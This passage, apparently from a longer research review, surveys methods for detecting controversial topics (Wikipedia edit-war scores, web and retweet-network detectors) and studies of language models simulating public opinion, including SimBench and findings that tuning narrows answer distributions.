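The last row of the table shows a gap in the protection. Ten newcomers add only 20 to the sum, but each raises E by one, just as a veteran would. A group of throwaway accounts could therefore push an article over the threshold, until an administrator stopped new accounts from editing it.

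### What the editors are fighting about

In January 2010, about 12,000 of the 3.2 million articles in the English Wikipedia scored above 1,000 for controversy, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues (2013), in *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia*, listed the ten highest-scoring articles in each of ten languages. The English list includes circumcision, which raises a value question about what parents may decide for a child, but it also includes global warming, Jesus and a list of World Wrestling Entertainment employees. Five of the ten Spanish articles are about football clubs.

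Wikipedia editors argue over what an article should contain, which often differs from the question a reader might ask an AI. For example, editors with opposite views on assisted dying can agree on how to describe both views fairly, as Wikipedia's due-weight rule requires. Editors can also argue for months over whether to call a city Gdańsk or Danzig, even if they agree about everything else.

The edit wars also involve few people. Yasseri and colleagues found that in many articles, the five most combative pairs of editors accounted for more than half of M over long periods. The discussion pages showed that arguments were seldom settled on their merits. Instead, people gave up from exhaustion, an outsider stepped in, or one group clearly outnumbered the other. Fighting over an article may therefore stop because one side won, not because the editors agreed.

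The score M rarely falls because it adds up all past fights. To tell whether a dispute is ongoing, an observer has to look at how fast M is growing. Yasseri and colleagues found that growth slowed almost to nothing in some articles as editors reached consensus. In others, periods of fighting and calm alternated, and in a few, such as the one on anarchism, the fighting never stopped. Outside events also restart old disputes. The score for Michael Jackson's article rose in response to events surrounding his life and death rather than new moral arguments.

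Sepehri Rad and Barbosa (2012), in *Identifying controversial articles in Wikipedia*, tested M against four other methods on 240 controversial and 240 uncontroversial articles. M classified 67 per cent of the articles correctly but identified only 55 per cent of the controversial ones. The best method classified 84 per cent correctly. It used a model trained on votes in Wikipedia's administrator elections to classify editors as allies or opponents, based on how they treated each other's work.

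Controversial articles are rare in ordinary use, so even the best method would flag mostly uncontroversial ones. Suppose that 10 articles in 1,000 are controversial. At the threshold used in the test, M would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 990. The best method would catch eight or nine and wrongly flag about 170. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the controversial articles.

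### Matching a page to its neighbours

Most web pages have no public editing history, so Dori-Hacohen and Allan, in *Automated Controversy Detection on the Web* (2015), used Wikipedia's instead. Their program searches Wikipedia for the ten most frequent words on a page, leaving out words like "the", and looks up the controversy scores of the articles it finds. The most accurate version uses eight articles and labels the page controversial if the highest M among them passes a threshold.

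This version classified 72 per cent of 129 test pages correctly, a modest gain over the 62 per cent that calling every page uncontroversial would have scored. A program that looked for emotional language did much worse, at 40 per cent, because it found emotion on about nine pages in ten.

Because the program takes the highest score among the matching articles, one high-scoring article is enough to mark a page as controversial. An essay explaining why slavery should be illegal would probably match articles on the American Civil War, the Confederacy and reparations, and editors have fought over subjects like these. The program would then report a controversy even though nobody disputes the essay's conclusion.

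Dori-Hacohen, Jensen and Allan, in *Controversy Detection in Wikipedia Using Collective Classification* (2016), tried to predict whether a Wikipedia article was controversial from its own editing statistics, from those of the articles linked to it, or from both. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the article's own statistics scored 0.69, those of the linked articles 0.79 and the combination 0.80. Controversial articles evidently cluster together, so linked articles are useful for finding controversial subjects. They are a poor way to identify a settled question, such as "should slavery be legal?", within a controversial subject.

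### The vocabulary of dispute

Controversial texts may use different words from other texts. In *Probabilistic Approaches to Controversy Detection* (2016), Jang, Foley and colleagues counted how often each word occurred in the Wikipedia summaries that a search engine returned for the single word "controversy", and in Wikipedia summaries in general. If a word is three times as common in the first group, its appearance on a page roughly triples the odds that the page is controversial. Their program multiplies these ratios together and compares the result with a cutoff.

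The method is very simple, but it scored 0.86 on the same scale from chance to perfect, compared with at most 0.74 for the neighbour method. Searching for "scandal" instead of "controversy" reduced the score to 0.72, and searching for "saga" did no better than chance.

Jang and colleagues took the idea from Peter Cramer, who studies the language of news. Cramer argues that a controversy can't necessarily be shown to exist apart from the texts that describe it, and that news reports help to create it. If so, a program that learns from the word "controversy" will have trouble with manufactured controversies. For example, it would have treated every newspaper report on the tobacco industry's "smoking controversy" as evidence of a controversy.

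In *Controversy in Context*, Sznajder, Gera and colleagues (2019) trained a program to identify controversial topics from the Wikipedia sentences that mention them, with the topic's name hidden. The words that best predicted controversy included "sexual", "religious", "movement" and "rights", some of which indicate a subject area more than a dispute. To see how much the program depended on subject area, they tested it on whole categories, such as religion, that they had left out of its training. The accuracy of one version fell from 86 to 78 per cent, so it had learned something beyond the subjects themselves.

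Sznajder and colleagues also produced one of the better sets of human judgements. At least ten people rated each of 3,561 topics on whether people were likely to argue about it. The raters' agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.53. The programs' scores correlated with these ratings at 0.59 to 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The raters were predicting arguments, though, not reporting their own views. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) trained a model on these ratings and used it to score social media posts. In the paper's examples, feminism and pornography are controversial, the 1956 Winter Olympics falls in the middle, and copyright is uncontroversial. Copyright raises hard questions about what authors are owed and for how long, but the word alone probably doesn't make people think of an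 argument. The researchers also found that posts on the same topic received quite different scores depending on their wording. This helps a moderator who wants to know which posts will start arguments, but a developer who wants to know whether a question is open needs a score that doesn't change with the wording.

### New topics and old training data

A detector that has memorised the last decade's controversies will miss new ones, which a developer is also least likely to have listed by hand. Linmans, van de Velde and Kanoulas (2018) measured this in *Improved and Robust Controversy Detection in General Web Pages* by training detectors on Wikipedia data from 2009 and testing them on data from 2018.

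A program that relied on exact words found 69 per cent of the controversial pages from 2018 when its training data came from the same year, but only 19 per cent when the data came from 2009. The results of two neural networks declined less, and each still found 56 per cent with the 2009 data. The networks used word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together, so a network that has learned from "euthanasia" may recognise "assisted dying". But when the researchers left a large topic out of the training data, one network found only 57 per cent of that topic's controversial pages and the other 72 per cent.

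These figures depend on a broad definition of controversy. Linmans and colleagues counted a page as controversial if it was within two links of Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A page about hospice gardening would have counted if a listed article on euthanasia linked to it.

### Camps in a retweet network

People on the same side of an argument tend to pass on one another's posts. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, used this to look for opposing camps on Twitter without reading what anyone wrote:

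1. Collect the posts that use a hashtag or closely related ones, and link two users if at least two retweets with the same hashtag have passed between them.
2. Divide the users into two large groups with as few links as possible between them.
3. Pick a side by tossing a coin, start from a random user there, and follow links at random until reaching one of the most retweeted users on either side. Repeat this many times.

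If people rarely pass on posts from the other camp, most of these random walks will end on the side where they began. The score is

P(XX) × P(YY) − P(YX) × P(XY),

where P(XY) is the probability that a walk that ended on side Y had started on side X. If 90 per cent of the walks that end on each side also began there, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8. If only half did, it is zero.

The researchers chose ten hashtags they knew were controversial, such as one about a ban on beef in India, and ten that were not, such as one for Mother's Day. The random-walk score separated the two groups better than the other network measures the researchers tried. The words people used didn't reliably separate the groups, but the strength of feeling did, because posts on the controversial topics varied more between positive and negative.

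They then ran the method on 924 trending hashtags from the summer of 2015. Most scored close to zero. A hashtag about the burning of black churches scored 0.33, a football match 0.31 and #nationalfriedchickenday 0.39. Vegetarians had used National Fried Chicken Day to argue with meat eaters about whether eating animals is wrong. The network revealed this value question, which a list of controversial words would have missed because it would not have included "fried chicken". The football score is more of a problem, because the supporters of the two clubs form separate camps but neither camp holds a position on what is right or fair.

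A high score may also be meaningless, because step 2 produces two groups whether or not the users have taken sides. In *Separating Polarization from Noise*, Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) randomly shuffled the links in real networks while keeping each user's number of links the same. A network about a British election debate scored 0.57, but its shuffled versions averaged 0.27, so nearly half of the score did not come from users splitting into camps. A Finnish network about a law on transgender rights scored 0.68, and its shuffled versions scored 0.74. That score was therefore no evidence that people in Finland disagreed about the law, though they may well have. Salloum and colleagues found the same weakness in all eight network scores they tested. Comparing each network's score with those of its shuffled versions separated divided networks from undivided ones much more accurately.

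### Asking a language model

A developer can now skip all this and ask a language model whether a topic is controversial. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of debates between AI models, used GPT-5 to choose news articles for the models to discuss. GPT-5 had to judge whether an article may cause public controversy, state the controversial question, rate how intense the dispute would be from 1 to 5, and explain why.

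A language model can assess a whole question, whereas older detectors mostly score topics. It can therefore, in principle, mark the legality of slavery as settled and reparations for slavery as open. It can also generate reasons for its rating, which a person can check.

However, the answer depends on how the prompt defines controversy. *The Deliberative Illusion* prompts for disputes that arise because readers have different levels of information. That definition suits a study of how information spreads, but it nearly excludes the disagreements that matter most here, which persist when everyone has the same facts.

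Such answers are hard to check, because most tests of controversy detectors compare the detectors' output with somebody's opinion about what is controversial. Garimella and colleagues picked their hashtags by hand. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a study of moderation by volunteers, also labelled its topics in advance, using domain knowledge and earlier research. The list of controversial topics in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) includes the death penalty and medical aid in dying, but also Pokémon Go and New Year's resolutions, so a detector that matched it perfectly would flag Pokémon Go as a topic on which people should hear both sides. The 3,561 topics that people rated in 2019 would make a better test, but the ratings are public, so a recent model may have been trained on them.

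Surveys are a more independent standard. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) compared language models with international surveys of moral attitudes. For each of 19 issues in the World Values Survey, such as divorce and euthanasia, they measured how much average opinion differed between countries and how much a model's moral judgements differed when prompts named those countries. The two measures should rise and fall together if a model captures which issues divide countries, but all five correlations were slightly negative and none was statistically significant.

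The models, which included GPT-2, were tiny and old by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the models people use now. The survey figures are also flawed, because the researchers replaced missing answers with 0 on a scale that began at 1 for "never justifiable". People who gave no answer therefore counted as more disapproving than anyone who did. The design is worth repeating with a recent model and cleaner data.

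A developer could also watch how a model behaves instead of asking for its opinion. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found that chat models changed their answers more between related questions on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. A developer could treat this inconsistency as a sign that a question is contested. But the gap was smallest for GPT-4o, at about 17 per cent, and a company can train a model to give one steady answer on euthanasia, which would remove the sign even though people would disagree as much as before.

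### Quiet questions and absent people

Edit wars, heated words and separate camps appear only when someone starts a public argument. Few people argue online about whether it is wrong to read a dead parent's diary, and Wikipedia is unlikely to have an article on it. A detector would find no signs of controversy, the same result it would give if people agreed. Doctors may also disagree for years, in journals and at the bedside, about how deeply to sedate a dying patient, yet never start an edit war.

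Some people are missing from the record. Prisoners can rarely post about prison labour, and people with advanced dementia can't post about the care they receive. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, so a program that searched Southern newspapers in 1835 would have found very few of their objections to slavery, though it could have found plenty of argument about tariffs.

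Polls also miss many of these people, but a pollster can at least compare a sample with the census to see who is missing. There is no comparable list of the people who might have edited an article but didn't.

### Coordinated accounts

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran thousands of Twitter accounts, many under invented American identities. In 2018 Ahmer Arif, Leo Stewart and Kate Starbird mapped retweets from 2016 American arguments about police shootings and Black Lives Matter. The network split into two camps, one for the movement and one against it, and the company's accounts were active in both.

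Americans already disagreed about the police, and the Russian company's accounts amplified both sides, much as fake comments did with net neutrality. A detector based on retweets counts each of these accounts as a person. If a campaign makes its accounts popular enough, they also become the points where the random walks end. If a large enough group of these accounts retweeted only one another, the detector could even count them as a separate camp, although no real people belonged to it.

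Campaigners can use the same tools to hide a dispute. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), a study of editors who maintain articles on the war in Ukraine, cites research on how a small group took control of the Croatian Wikipedia. The group dismantled policies that supported neutrality and introduced far-right narratives and disinformation. M would be poor at detecting such a case, because once a group has driven out its opponents, nobody is left to revert its edits. The score then stops growing and the articles look peaceful.

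Comparing the same article in several languages might reveal that one group has taken over a version, since the group would find it hard to capture all of them. But versions also differ for innocent reasons. Of the 100 most contested English articles that Yasseri and colleagues identified, 67 were not among the top 100 in German, French or Spanish. A difference between versions doesn't prove tampering, but it is a reason to read the articles and their discussion pages.

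### Which disputes leave a trace

Reasonable disagreement usually shows up in online behaviour when it is heated. Yasseri and colleagues used edit histories to identify the English Wikipedia article on euthanasia as highly disputed, although no editor had tagged it as controversial. But the edit history does not reliably show whether the editors were informed or sincere, and a calmer disagreement between equally informed and sincere editors might have left no trace.

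Fringe dissent can make a question look just as contested. Homeopathy is among the 100 most fought-over articles in the English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias, although medical scientists broadly agree that it works no better than a placebo. Unlike a poll, M can't show that a view has few supporters, because a few persistent editors can keep an edit war going for years, and each of their disputes counts for more as they make more edits.

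These detectors handle manufactured controversy worst, because they count activity and campaigns produce activity. But their records are timestamped, so they can show when a dispute began more precisely than polls taken years apart. If a quarrel about net neutrality begins within an hour, among accounts that all opened in the same week, an investigator has a lead. A developer could also use the detectors as a starting point, to list questions that pollsters have not yet asked, as long as nobody assumes that a question missing from the list is settled.

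## Language models that simulate public opinion

A language model can produce survey figures for a question that no pollster has asked and nobody has argued about online. A developer who wants to know how many British adults think it wrong to read a dead parent's diary can describe a thousand imaginary adults to a model and have it answer for each one, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a survey. But the figures can show how contested a question is only if the simulated answers are distributed roughly like real people's. Models have often got this distribution wrong, even when their averages were about right.

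### Three ways to get a distribution

Researchers mostly use one of these methods to get a distribution of answers from a model:

- In repeated sampling, they put the same question to the model many times and count its answers. They can also read off the probability that the model assigns to each answer.
- With simulated respondents, they describe a person, such as a 45-year-old Catholic nurse who votes Republican, and have the model answer as that person. They repeat this with enough descriptions to resemble a population.
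- With stated percentages, they ask the model to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer.

The same model can give very different results depending on whether it is asked for its own answer or for an estimate of public opinion. Asked a hundred times whether doctors may help terminally ill patients die, a tuned model might say yes 97 times, yet estimate that only 60 per cent of the population would say yes. The 97 yes answers show how the model tends to respond and are not an estimate of public opinion. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that stated percentages matched the shape of human opinion, while answer probabilities reflected what the model itself would answer.

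A model can correctly estimate how evenly opinion is split but get the majority wrong. For example, it might estimate that 60 per cent of a country supports assisted dying when 60 per cent opposes it. This mistake doesn't affect the measure of how contested the question is, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which view was in the minority.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes the skill of answering as a respondent from the skill of estimating a population's answers. It recommends base models for simulations in which the model writes as a particular person.

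The term "silicon sampling" comes from Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the demographic backgrounds of people in a large American election survey. The model reproduced the overall pattern of opinion, but Ku, Liu and colleagues point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) that Argyle's team did not evaluate whether it answered correctly for each individual. James Bisbee and colleagues reported early problems with this method in 2024. They had ChatGPT take on the profiles of real respondents and rate groups such as Muslims and Republicans. Its ratings were close to the human ones on average but varied too little, and the same prompt gave different results in April and July 2023 because the model had changed.

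### How SimBench scores a prediction

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) was meant to replace many small tests with one large one. It puts 20 existing datasets into the same multiple-choice format, including opinion surveys from Africa and Latin America, personality questionnaires and moral dilemmas. The original respondents came from more than 130 countries. The researchers had 45 models predict what share of people chose each answer, either in a whole dataset or in a group such as women or regular worshippers. They prompted tuned models for percentages and used the probabilities that base models assigned to each answer.

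The score depends on the distance between the prediction and the human answers, which is the share of answers that would have to move for the two to match. On a yes-or-no question, this is simply the difference between the predicted and actual shares of yes answers. Hu and colleagues compare it with the distance of a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction / distance of the uniform guess)

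A perfect prediction scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse than a uniform guess is negative.

This version of the score works poorly on divided questions. Suppose a model predicts a 90/10 split. If the truth is 95/5, the prediction is off by 5 points and the uniform guess by 45, so the score is 100 × (1 − 5/45), or 89. If the truth is 60/40, the prediction is off by 30 points and the uniform guess by 10, so the score is 100 × (1 − 30/10), or −200. A penalty is justified when a model mistakes a contested question for a nearly settled one. But if the truth is 60/40, even a prediction of 65/35 would score 50, although it is also off by 5 points. If people split 50/50, the uniform guess is perfect and the formula divides by zero.

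Hu and colleagues therefore divide the error by the average distance of the uniform guess over the whole dataset. In a dataset with only these two questions, that average would be (45 + 10)/2 = 27.5 points, and an error of 5 points on either question would lower its score by 18 points.

| Prediction | Truth | Simple score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 95/5 | 89 | 82 |
| 90/10 | 60/40 | −200 | −9 |
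| 50/50 | 95/5 | 0 | −64 |
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 0 | 64 |

As a side effect of the correction, a model that always predicts an even split scores well on divided questions and badly on settled ones, though its average score is still zero.

The best model on SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100, so its error was about 60 per cent of the uniform guess's. Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, but letting Claude reason before answering slightly lowered its score, to 39.5. All these models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, because across eight of the tested models the SimBench score correlated very strongly with the score on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning.

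### What instruction tuning does to predictions

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as the human answers became more evenly spread, and it disappeared at about 80 per cent of the maximum entropy, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On the most divided questions, tuning made the predictions worse. We should therefore expect tuning to improve predictions of how people answer when asked whether slavery should be legal, but to worsen them when the question is whether doctor-assisted suicide is morally acceptable, on which Americans are almost evenly split.

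Tuning narrows the spread of a model's answers because the model can usually get the most reward by concentrating on one high-scoring answer. In base training, a model does badly if it assigns almost no probability to something that people often write. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning directly raises the SimBench score by about 6.5 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and that the narrower spread lowers it by 1.7.

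Part of the pattern may come from the test itself. The tuned and base models gave their predictions by different methods, and the corrected score favours flat predictions on divided questions. Some of the base models' advantage could therefore come from making flatter predictions, not from predicting opinion more skilfully.

Further training doesn't have to narrow the spread of a model's answers. Centaur, a Llama model trained on the results of psychology experiments, improved on its base model while preserving more of the variety in people's answers. But it scored only 8.5, about half as much as the ordinary tuned version.

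Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on a questionnaire about conspiracy beliefs. Scores were about 10 points lower when models predicted the answers of people with a particular level of religious practice than when they predicted the whole population's, but only about 1 point lower for men or women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed, so these drops are probably near the upper limit. Still, religious practice matters a great deal to views on abortion and assisted dying, and a model that gets its effect wrong will also get wrong who disagrees and how strongly.

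### Too little disagreement about moral dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated sampling on dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, for example by refusing to pay for a brother's studies. To stop models from recalling the original discussions, the researchers had a model reword each post and kept only the 7 per cent it could no longer identify as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 each. The researchers collected the same number of verdicts from each of ten models.

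The models' share of "acceptable" verdicts came close to the human share when more than 90 per cent of people agreed, but the error rose as agreement fell. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points, so where people split 50/50, a model would typically split about 84/16.

A model that always gives the majority's answer would produce much the same pattern, because its error equals the size of the minority, which is 5 points on a 95/5 dilemma and 40 on a 60/40 one. Chance also contributes, but two random samples of 32 from an evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average, far less than 34. The models also judged an abstract retelling, while the people had read the full post, which may account for some of the difference. Assigning the models ages and genders to imitate did not help, and pooling several models reduced the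 error on the most divided dilemmas only to about 30 points.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions but only 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 per cent of the models' mentions and less than 6 per cent of people's. A developer who asks a model to list what is at stake in a dispute could easily miss less common considerations, such as a child's welfare. Prompting the models with values that people tend to raise on each topic improved the match with human verdicts by 64 per cent. But it increased the variety of values by only 13 per cent, and it requires collecting people's reasons first.

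Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar collapse in 25 models. They prepared 2,262 everyday situations, each with two possible actions, and asked ten people to choose between them. They also asked each model for advice 20 times per situation, instructing it to recommend one action. Where people were evenly divided, an average of more than 91 per cent of a model's answers favoured the same action.

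Ten models from different families also agreed with one another more than 83 per cent of the time in these situations. If the models had been as divided as people, the larger side would have averaged about 62 per cent of the ten by chance. A user who switches to another company's chatbot is therefore unlikely to hear the other view.

The models were instructed to choose, so they could not give the neutral answers that a chatbot might otherwise give. The situations tested traits such as empathy and assertiveness more than moral principles. Even when people largely agreed, some leading models recommended the opposite in 15 to 20 per cent of cases, so the models were not just exaggerating the majority view.

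Models may also shrink the differences between countries. Mohammadi and colleagues found that moral scores had a variance of 0.075 in the World Values Survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the small, old models they tested, which also failed to identify the issues that divide countries. They derived the models' scores from the probabilities of sentences such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable", so the two scales may not be strictly comparable. The result fits the pattern in larger models but is weak evidence by itself.

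### Simulated answers compared with real surveys

Asking for percentages avoids much of this collapse. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 political questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, the model answered 20 times as a member of the group, and separately stated the group's percentages. The stated percentages were closer to the real answers than the simulated answers were in 77.3 per cent of the 1,680 cases.

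The simulated group members often gave the same answer all 20 times, partly because they all had the same description, while real conservative white women, for example, differ in age, religion and income. The stated percentages were slightly too spread out, and overstated disagreement most on questions where people agreed. A developer who relied on these percentages would be less likely to miss a contested question, but might conclude that a minority favours slavery when hardly anyone does.

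Gong and colleagues could also forecast how accurate the stated percentages would be before asking the model for them. On new questions, the forecast explained about half of the variation in error. A developer could use the model's estimate where the expected error is small and pay for a poll where it is large. But building the forecast requires real survey answers, and a forecast based on American politics might not work for family dilemmas. The survey's results may also have been in GPT-4o-mini's training text, which would make its estimates look more accurate than they would be on a question nobody had polled.

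Ku and colleagues used a 2024 survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan. They gave three language models each person's answers to 28 questions and had them predict that person's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent for always choosing the most popular answer and 58.3 per cent for a conventional statistical program trained on about 960 of the respondents.

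That is respectable for a model with no training on the survey. However, the prompts included the real distribution of answers in the whole population, and anyone with those figures can see how divided people are without a simulation.

The models' accuracy ranged from 67 per cent on the question of which party would do most for welfare to 23 per cent on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. The independence question had eleven possible answers, which made an exact match harder, but the statistical program still got 56 per cent right. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on this sensitive subject. If so, simulations may be least reliable on the questions where a developer most needs to know how people disagree.

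Their study also suggests that programs other than language models can produce too little spread. The language models' predictions had 67 to 85 per cent of the human spread on average, and the statistical program's had 72 per cent. Any program that picks the most likely answer for each person will leave out many of the unlikely answers that people give.

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), a working draft, is more pessimistic. It tested at least 18 models by having them answer 30 policy questions as the respondents to a 2021 American survey. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the smallest average error, at 8 percentage points, and correctly identified the majority position on 25 of the 30 questions. The later Gemini 3 Flash averaged 9 points. An error of 8 points matters little on an evenly divided question, but mistaking a 95/5 split for 87/13 raises the estimate of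 normalised contention from 0.19 to 0.45.

Errors were also larger within parties than in the national figures. Gemini 2.0 Flash's median error was 12 points for Democrats and 25 for Republicans. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on partisan stereotypes and did worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans.

The order of the details in a person's profile changed the simulated answers even when the wording stayed the same. Shor and colleagues tried 100 random orders for the same 200 people with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Simulated support for one abortion policy, with exceptions for rape, incest and the mother's life, ranged from 21 to 41 per cent. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but repeating the check on a current one would be inexpensive. A developer who skips it can't tell how much of a result comes from the prompt.

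The polling firm Verasight has published several tests in which simulated respondents did poorly. It sells surveys of real people, so it gains if simulations look bad, but it prints the real and simulated answers side by side. In Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, 43 per cent of people called an undergraduate degree "somewhat important" in today's job market, but every simulated respondent did. Another 43 per cent figure came from a healthcare question, where that share of people said it had always been easy to get the care they needed, but no simulated respondent did. These questions are about jobs and personal experience, and models may do better on values. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, its earlier simulations were much less accurate about brands and products than about politics, probably because the training text covers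 politics more.

A larger silicon sample doesn't solve the problem. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, going from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. For 5,000 randomly chosen real people, sampling error would usually be under 1.4 points, so a margin of error based on the size of a silicon sample would greatly understate the error. The simulation also made each party's supporters look more evenly split than they were, whereas Shor and colleagues found that their models relied on party stereotypes. Developers therefore can't apply one standard correction to all simulations.

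### Newer models and training on survey data

A newer model does not always help much. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* noted negligible gains from GPT-5. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 and found that a quick, cheap sampling method worked at least as well as the slow traditional one, but still advised great caution with both.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports considerably better results. Given a few examples, Claude Opus 5.5 came within a distance of 0.061 of the real answers to European opinion surveys and 0.033 on a set of new questions, so only about 3 to 6 per cent of the answers would have had to change for the two sets to match. A specialised simulator that can run on a laptop did equally well on the surveys and slightly worse on the new questions.

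These distances may be small partly because the test was easy. On another set of questions, a baseline that used the national figure had a distance of 0.056, compared with 0.045 for the specialised simulator. If groups within a country differ so little, a model can do well by reproducing the national result. That is less useful when nobody has measured the national result.

Training on survey answers can correct the spread of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four models on three large surveys, then compared how often two random answers from a model were the same and how often two random people's answers were. This rate equals 1 minus contention if any two different answers count as a conflict. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, the median result for every model and survey was within 10 per cent of the human figure. Small training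 sets can make the spread worse, as happened with one of the models.

An error of 10 per cent could turn a 60/40 split into 69/31, which most thresholds would still class as contested. But it could also turn 95/5 into 90/10, doubling the minority's share. Half of the questions may also have had errors larger than the median.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) trains a model on respondents' profiles and answers, then tests it on survey rounds it has not seen. As the title suggests, the aim is to supplement human surveys, which seems sensible. A developer could ask a few hundred people about the dead parent's diary and use a model to predict the answers of groups that the sample barely covers. But these will often be the less common groups on which Shor and colleagues found the largest errors, so the developer would still need to interview some people from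 those groups.

### Quality checks on simulated opinion

Checking a simulation against a full survey costs as much as running the survey. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two cheaper checks to run first.

The logical consistency check tests whether a population's simulated average lies between the averages of the groups that make it up, as a real average must. If simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 and simulated women rate it at 4, a rating of 5 from the simulated average person fails the check. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women to explain the average on every claim about a topic, because the population doesn't change from one claim to the next.

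The expectations check compares simulated differences between groups with what people who know the subject would expect, or with a small survey. For example, men and women should give similar ratings to the claim that a circle is round, but they should differ, on average, in how harmful they rate claims about abortion.

Neumann and colleagues applied the checks to nine models, using 160 claims of the kind fact-checkers review. On four divisive topics, the average fell between the men's and women's ratings for at least 80 per cent of claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. A single mix of men and women could explain the averages in only 19 of the 96.

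No model met expectations on both the circle and abortion. The GPT-3.5 models produced a gender gap even on obvious facts, while newer models tended to shrink or erase real differences on abortion, immigration and gay rights. If an AI used such simulations to judge value questions, the older models' errors would tend to make it treat settled questions as contested, while the newer models' errors would tend to make it settle contested questions too early. Training GPT-3.5 on people's ratings of 40 claims made the differences between groups realistic but did not make the averages consistent.

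The consistency check may be slightly unfair to newer models. If a model gives men and women almost identical ratings, a tiny random variation can put the average outside the range. But almost identical ratings are themselves an error on a topic where men and women differ.

A developer could adapt both checks to value questions. The model's stated percentages should show near-unanimity on whether slavery should be legal and clear division on assisted dying, and a country's figure should lie between those for its religious and non-religious residents. A model that fails is not worth using on the question about the diary. Passing shows only that the figures could describe a real population, so the developer would still have to find out whether they do.

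### When a model judges its own answer

An AI often has to decide whether a question is contested while it is writing the answer. A tuned model cannot reliably do this by answering the question 20 times behind the scenes and checking whether the answers differ. The test is circular, because the training that pushed the model towards one answer also removed the variation that would have marked the question as open. If a question counted as settled when at least 90 per cent of a model's answers agreed, many models in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study would have classed situations that divided people evenly as settled.

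Other companies' models don't provide an independent check, because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. Agreement among many models therefore adds little evidence beyond one model's answer.

Letting a model be undecided may not help much either. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had people and models choose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Over 14 pairs of patients, people chose against the majority 17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for eight models. In a further experiment, the models rarely expressed indecision even when they could choose to flip a coin. Training them on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, but still not quite in the way people did.

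Asking a model to state percentages partly avoids the circularity, because the model can favour one answer and still estimate that half the population rejects it. But the same training produces both the answer and the estimate. If that training led the model to treat a view as unacceptable, the model might also underestimate how many people hold it, and nothing in the output would reveal the error.

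To detect such errors, a company needs answers from people. It could put a random selection of the value questions users ask to a probability sample and count how often the model had called a divided question settled. If the company tested only well-known questions such as abortion, the model might pass by reproducing published polls.

### Which kinds of dissent a simulation can show

When pollsters have often measured a disagreement, as with assisted dying, the percentages a model states will probably show a large split. But the model is then mostly a convenient way to look up polls, and a web search would also give the date and the source. Simulated respondents are more likely to show too little disagreement, especially within a group. If two Catholic nurses of the same age disagree about assisted dying, a model may well simulate the same answer for both.

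Simulating public opinion with a language model cannot establish that a disagreement is reasonable, because a simulation has no respondents who could be informed or sincere. The model can write a good argument for a view that nobody holds, and it can miss the arguments of people who seldom write.

Language models tend to exaggerate small dissenting minorities when they state percentages directly, while simulated respondents may leave them out, particularly if safety training discourages their views. So a silicon sample that shows 3 per cent support for slavery, or none, is almost no evidence of how many people support it. The poor SimBench results on conspiracy beliefs suggest the same caution about other unpopular views.

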